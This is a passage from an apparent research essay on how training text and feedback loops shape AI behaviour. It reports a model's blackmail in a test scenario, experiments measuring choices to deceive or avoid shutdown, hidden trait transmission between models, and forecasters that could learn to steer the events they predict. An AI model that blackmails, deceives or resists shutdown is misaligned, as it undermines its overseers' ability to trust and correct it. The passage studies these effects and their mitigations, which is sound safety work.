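Text about AI may also affect how later models behave. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes its Opus 4 model's blackmail in a test scenario mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.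 Documents added to the training text made up about 1 percent of it and described AIs in scenarios like those in the test questions based on articles.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions based on articles | Misaligned choices, questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
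| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Some of the effect survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with added stories of aligned AI made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time on the article-based questions, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained with added stories of misaligned AI no longer did worse than the ordinary model at that stage, and in fact did better.

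OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested a model similar to o4-mini that was trained on 230,000 of the same documents and then trained further in reasoning. It found smaller differences on the original questions and no consistent differences in more realistic conversations and agent tasks. These results make the method look less promising, but they also make the danger look less serious. Training on text about AI can evidently change a model's answers to questions that resemble that text, but the evidence for wider effects is weak.

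Removing text about AI might not stop every influence of one generation of models on the next. IBM Think's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* describes a study, led by Alex Cloud, in which one model passed traits to another through generated data in a form that ordinary filtering would miss.

All these experiments used language models. Tice and colleagues' test, for example, measures how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. A Predictor would store a science-fiction novel as something a novelist wrote, and nobody would ask it to play the AI in the novel. The effect should therefore be weaker in a Predictor, but nobody appears to have trained one to check.

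### Would a closed loop create an agent?

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that letting models learn from the results of their own outputs would make them more like agents. It draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that says an animal reduces the difference between what it expects and what it senses both by revising its expectations and by acting to make the world match them.

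On this view, a language model already acts on the world. Its words appear on web pages, users carry out its plans, other software runs on its output, and people pick up ideas from it. In 2023 it mostly lacked a way to perceive the results, because developers trained a new generation only about once a year and few of the previous generation's effects appeared in the new data. Kulveit and colleagues expected this gap to close in three ways. Developers might train on web text that earlier models had written, fine-tune on users' conversations, or update a model continuously from its outputs and users' responses.

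They predicted that models would then learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them agents. They also expected the models to learn more about themselves, much as a person watching dozens of security cameras could find themselves on the screens by waving a hand.

The bank example supports only part of this argument. Adding each year's results to the next year's dataset closes the loop, but the forecasts settle at 2/3 instead of moving on to 1, where the prediction error is lowest. Retraining, like a stop-gradient, treats the latest outcomes as fixed. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, too, learners under ordinary training nearly always left the advantage unused until the researchers began copying the most successful ones. A closed loop therefore seems to need something more to produce a drive to change the world, such as selection by later results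 or a learner that plans ahead. Kulveit and colleagues' prediction about self-knowledge is more convincing, because a later version's records would include both what its predecessors announced and what happened next.

### What developers can do between versions

As one precaution, a Scientist AI stores each old forecast in the new dataset as a dated claim by a named source. This stops later versions from treating earlier versions' forecasts as fact, which is how errors build up in model collapse.

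This approach requires a great deal of work to trace where claims came from. Newspapers and analysts will repeat a forecast without saying whose it was. If ten articles repeated the same forecast and the Predictor treated each as independent evidence that doubled the odds of failure, it would multiply the odds by 1,024. Bengio and colleagues describe what the labelling process must achieve but do not give an algorithm for it, and they expect it to make occasional mistakes.

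Labelling claims does not account for the real failures that a forecast causes. To do that, a later version of the predictor has to model the earlier announcement as an intervention. It can then attribute the 16 extra failures per hundred banks to the announcement, whereas a model without a forecaster in it would wrongly attribute them to fraud. But the announcement's effect is harder to learn than a failure rate. If the regulator announced 0.4 for every such bank in the same year that a recession began, the records would not show which of the two caused the extra failures, however many banks they covered.

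Withholding some answers at random would separate the effect of the announcement from that of the recession. Suppose the regulator withholds 100 of 1,000 forecasts and publishes the rest. About 56 percent of the published group would fail, compared with 40 percent of the withheld group, a difference of 16 percentage points with a standard error of about 5. The recession would affect both groups, so the difference would measure the effect of the announcement. Withholding only 10 forecasts would raise the standard error to about 15 points, which is too large to learn anything useful from one year of data.

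Withholding answers in this way is close to the counterfactual oracle's random erasures, but here it mainly gives later versions records of banks that received no forecast. It harms the people who needed those answers. If a published warning would lead the central bank to rescue a bank and cut its chance of failure from 0.8 to 0.2, withholding 100 such warnings would lead to about 60 more failures. Comparing banks with and without published forecasts may also understate the effect of publishing, because news about one bank can frighten depositors at another.

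Developers also have to choose between finished versions, and the 2026 design lets them use only measures based on fixed data. This removes the advantage of the recipe with the doubled penalty, but a careless test on old data can favour the wrong answer. On records from before the first forecast, the expected error is 0.240 for an answer of 0.4 and 0.311 for an answer of 2/3, although 2/3 is the accurate figure to publish. Each test question therefore has to state what the regulator announced, if anything. A good Predictor would then answer 0.4 if the regulator announced nothing and 0.56 if it announced 0.4.

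Developers who follow this rule also give up the most direct evidence of how well a version works, at least until its results enter a later dataset. A fixed dataset may also still contain the effects of earlier versions. If a predictor has spent years announcing a 0.9 chance that the nervous bank will fail, the records don't show that 0.1 would also have been correct had it been announced. Candidates can't gain by steering outcomes, because all of them are judged on the same records, but the old forecast still influences their answers. Withholding a few answers would help here too, by showing how rarely the bank fails when nobody publishes a forecast.

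### People as a feedback channel

People also choose the data, versions and budgets, and they usually look at results when they do. Bengio and colleagues exclude deliberate selection of data to steer events, and they think such selection is very unlikely to happen by accident. That seems reasonable for one run, but less so for a long series in which engineers keep buying data from whichever suppliers seemed to improve the last set of published forecasts.

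Funding can have the same effect. If a funder ranked forecasting teams by their published record each year, closed the worst fifth and gave their budgets to the best fifth, it would be selecting teams the way population-based training selects models. This would favour teams whose forecasts made events more predictable. Customers who move to the forecaster with the best record strengthen this selection, and no company's internal audit would cover their choices.

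Funders could make safer comparisons using withheld answers. If the forecast for the original bank is withheld, no depositor reads it, so an answer of 1 has an expected error of 0.60, compared with 0.24 for an answer of 0.4. Funders could also use questions that no forecast can affect, such as what a molecule does in a dish. Customers would still see mainly the published forecasts, where an answer of 1 has the lower error.
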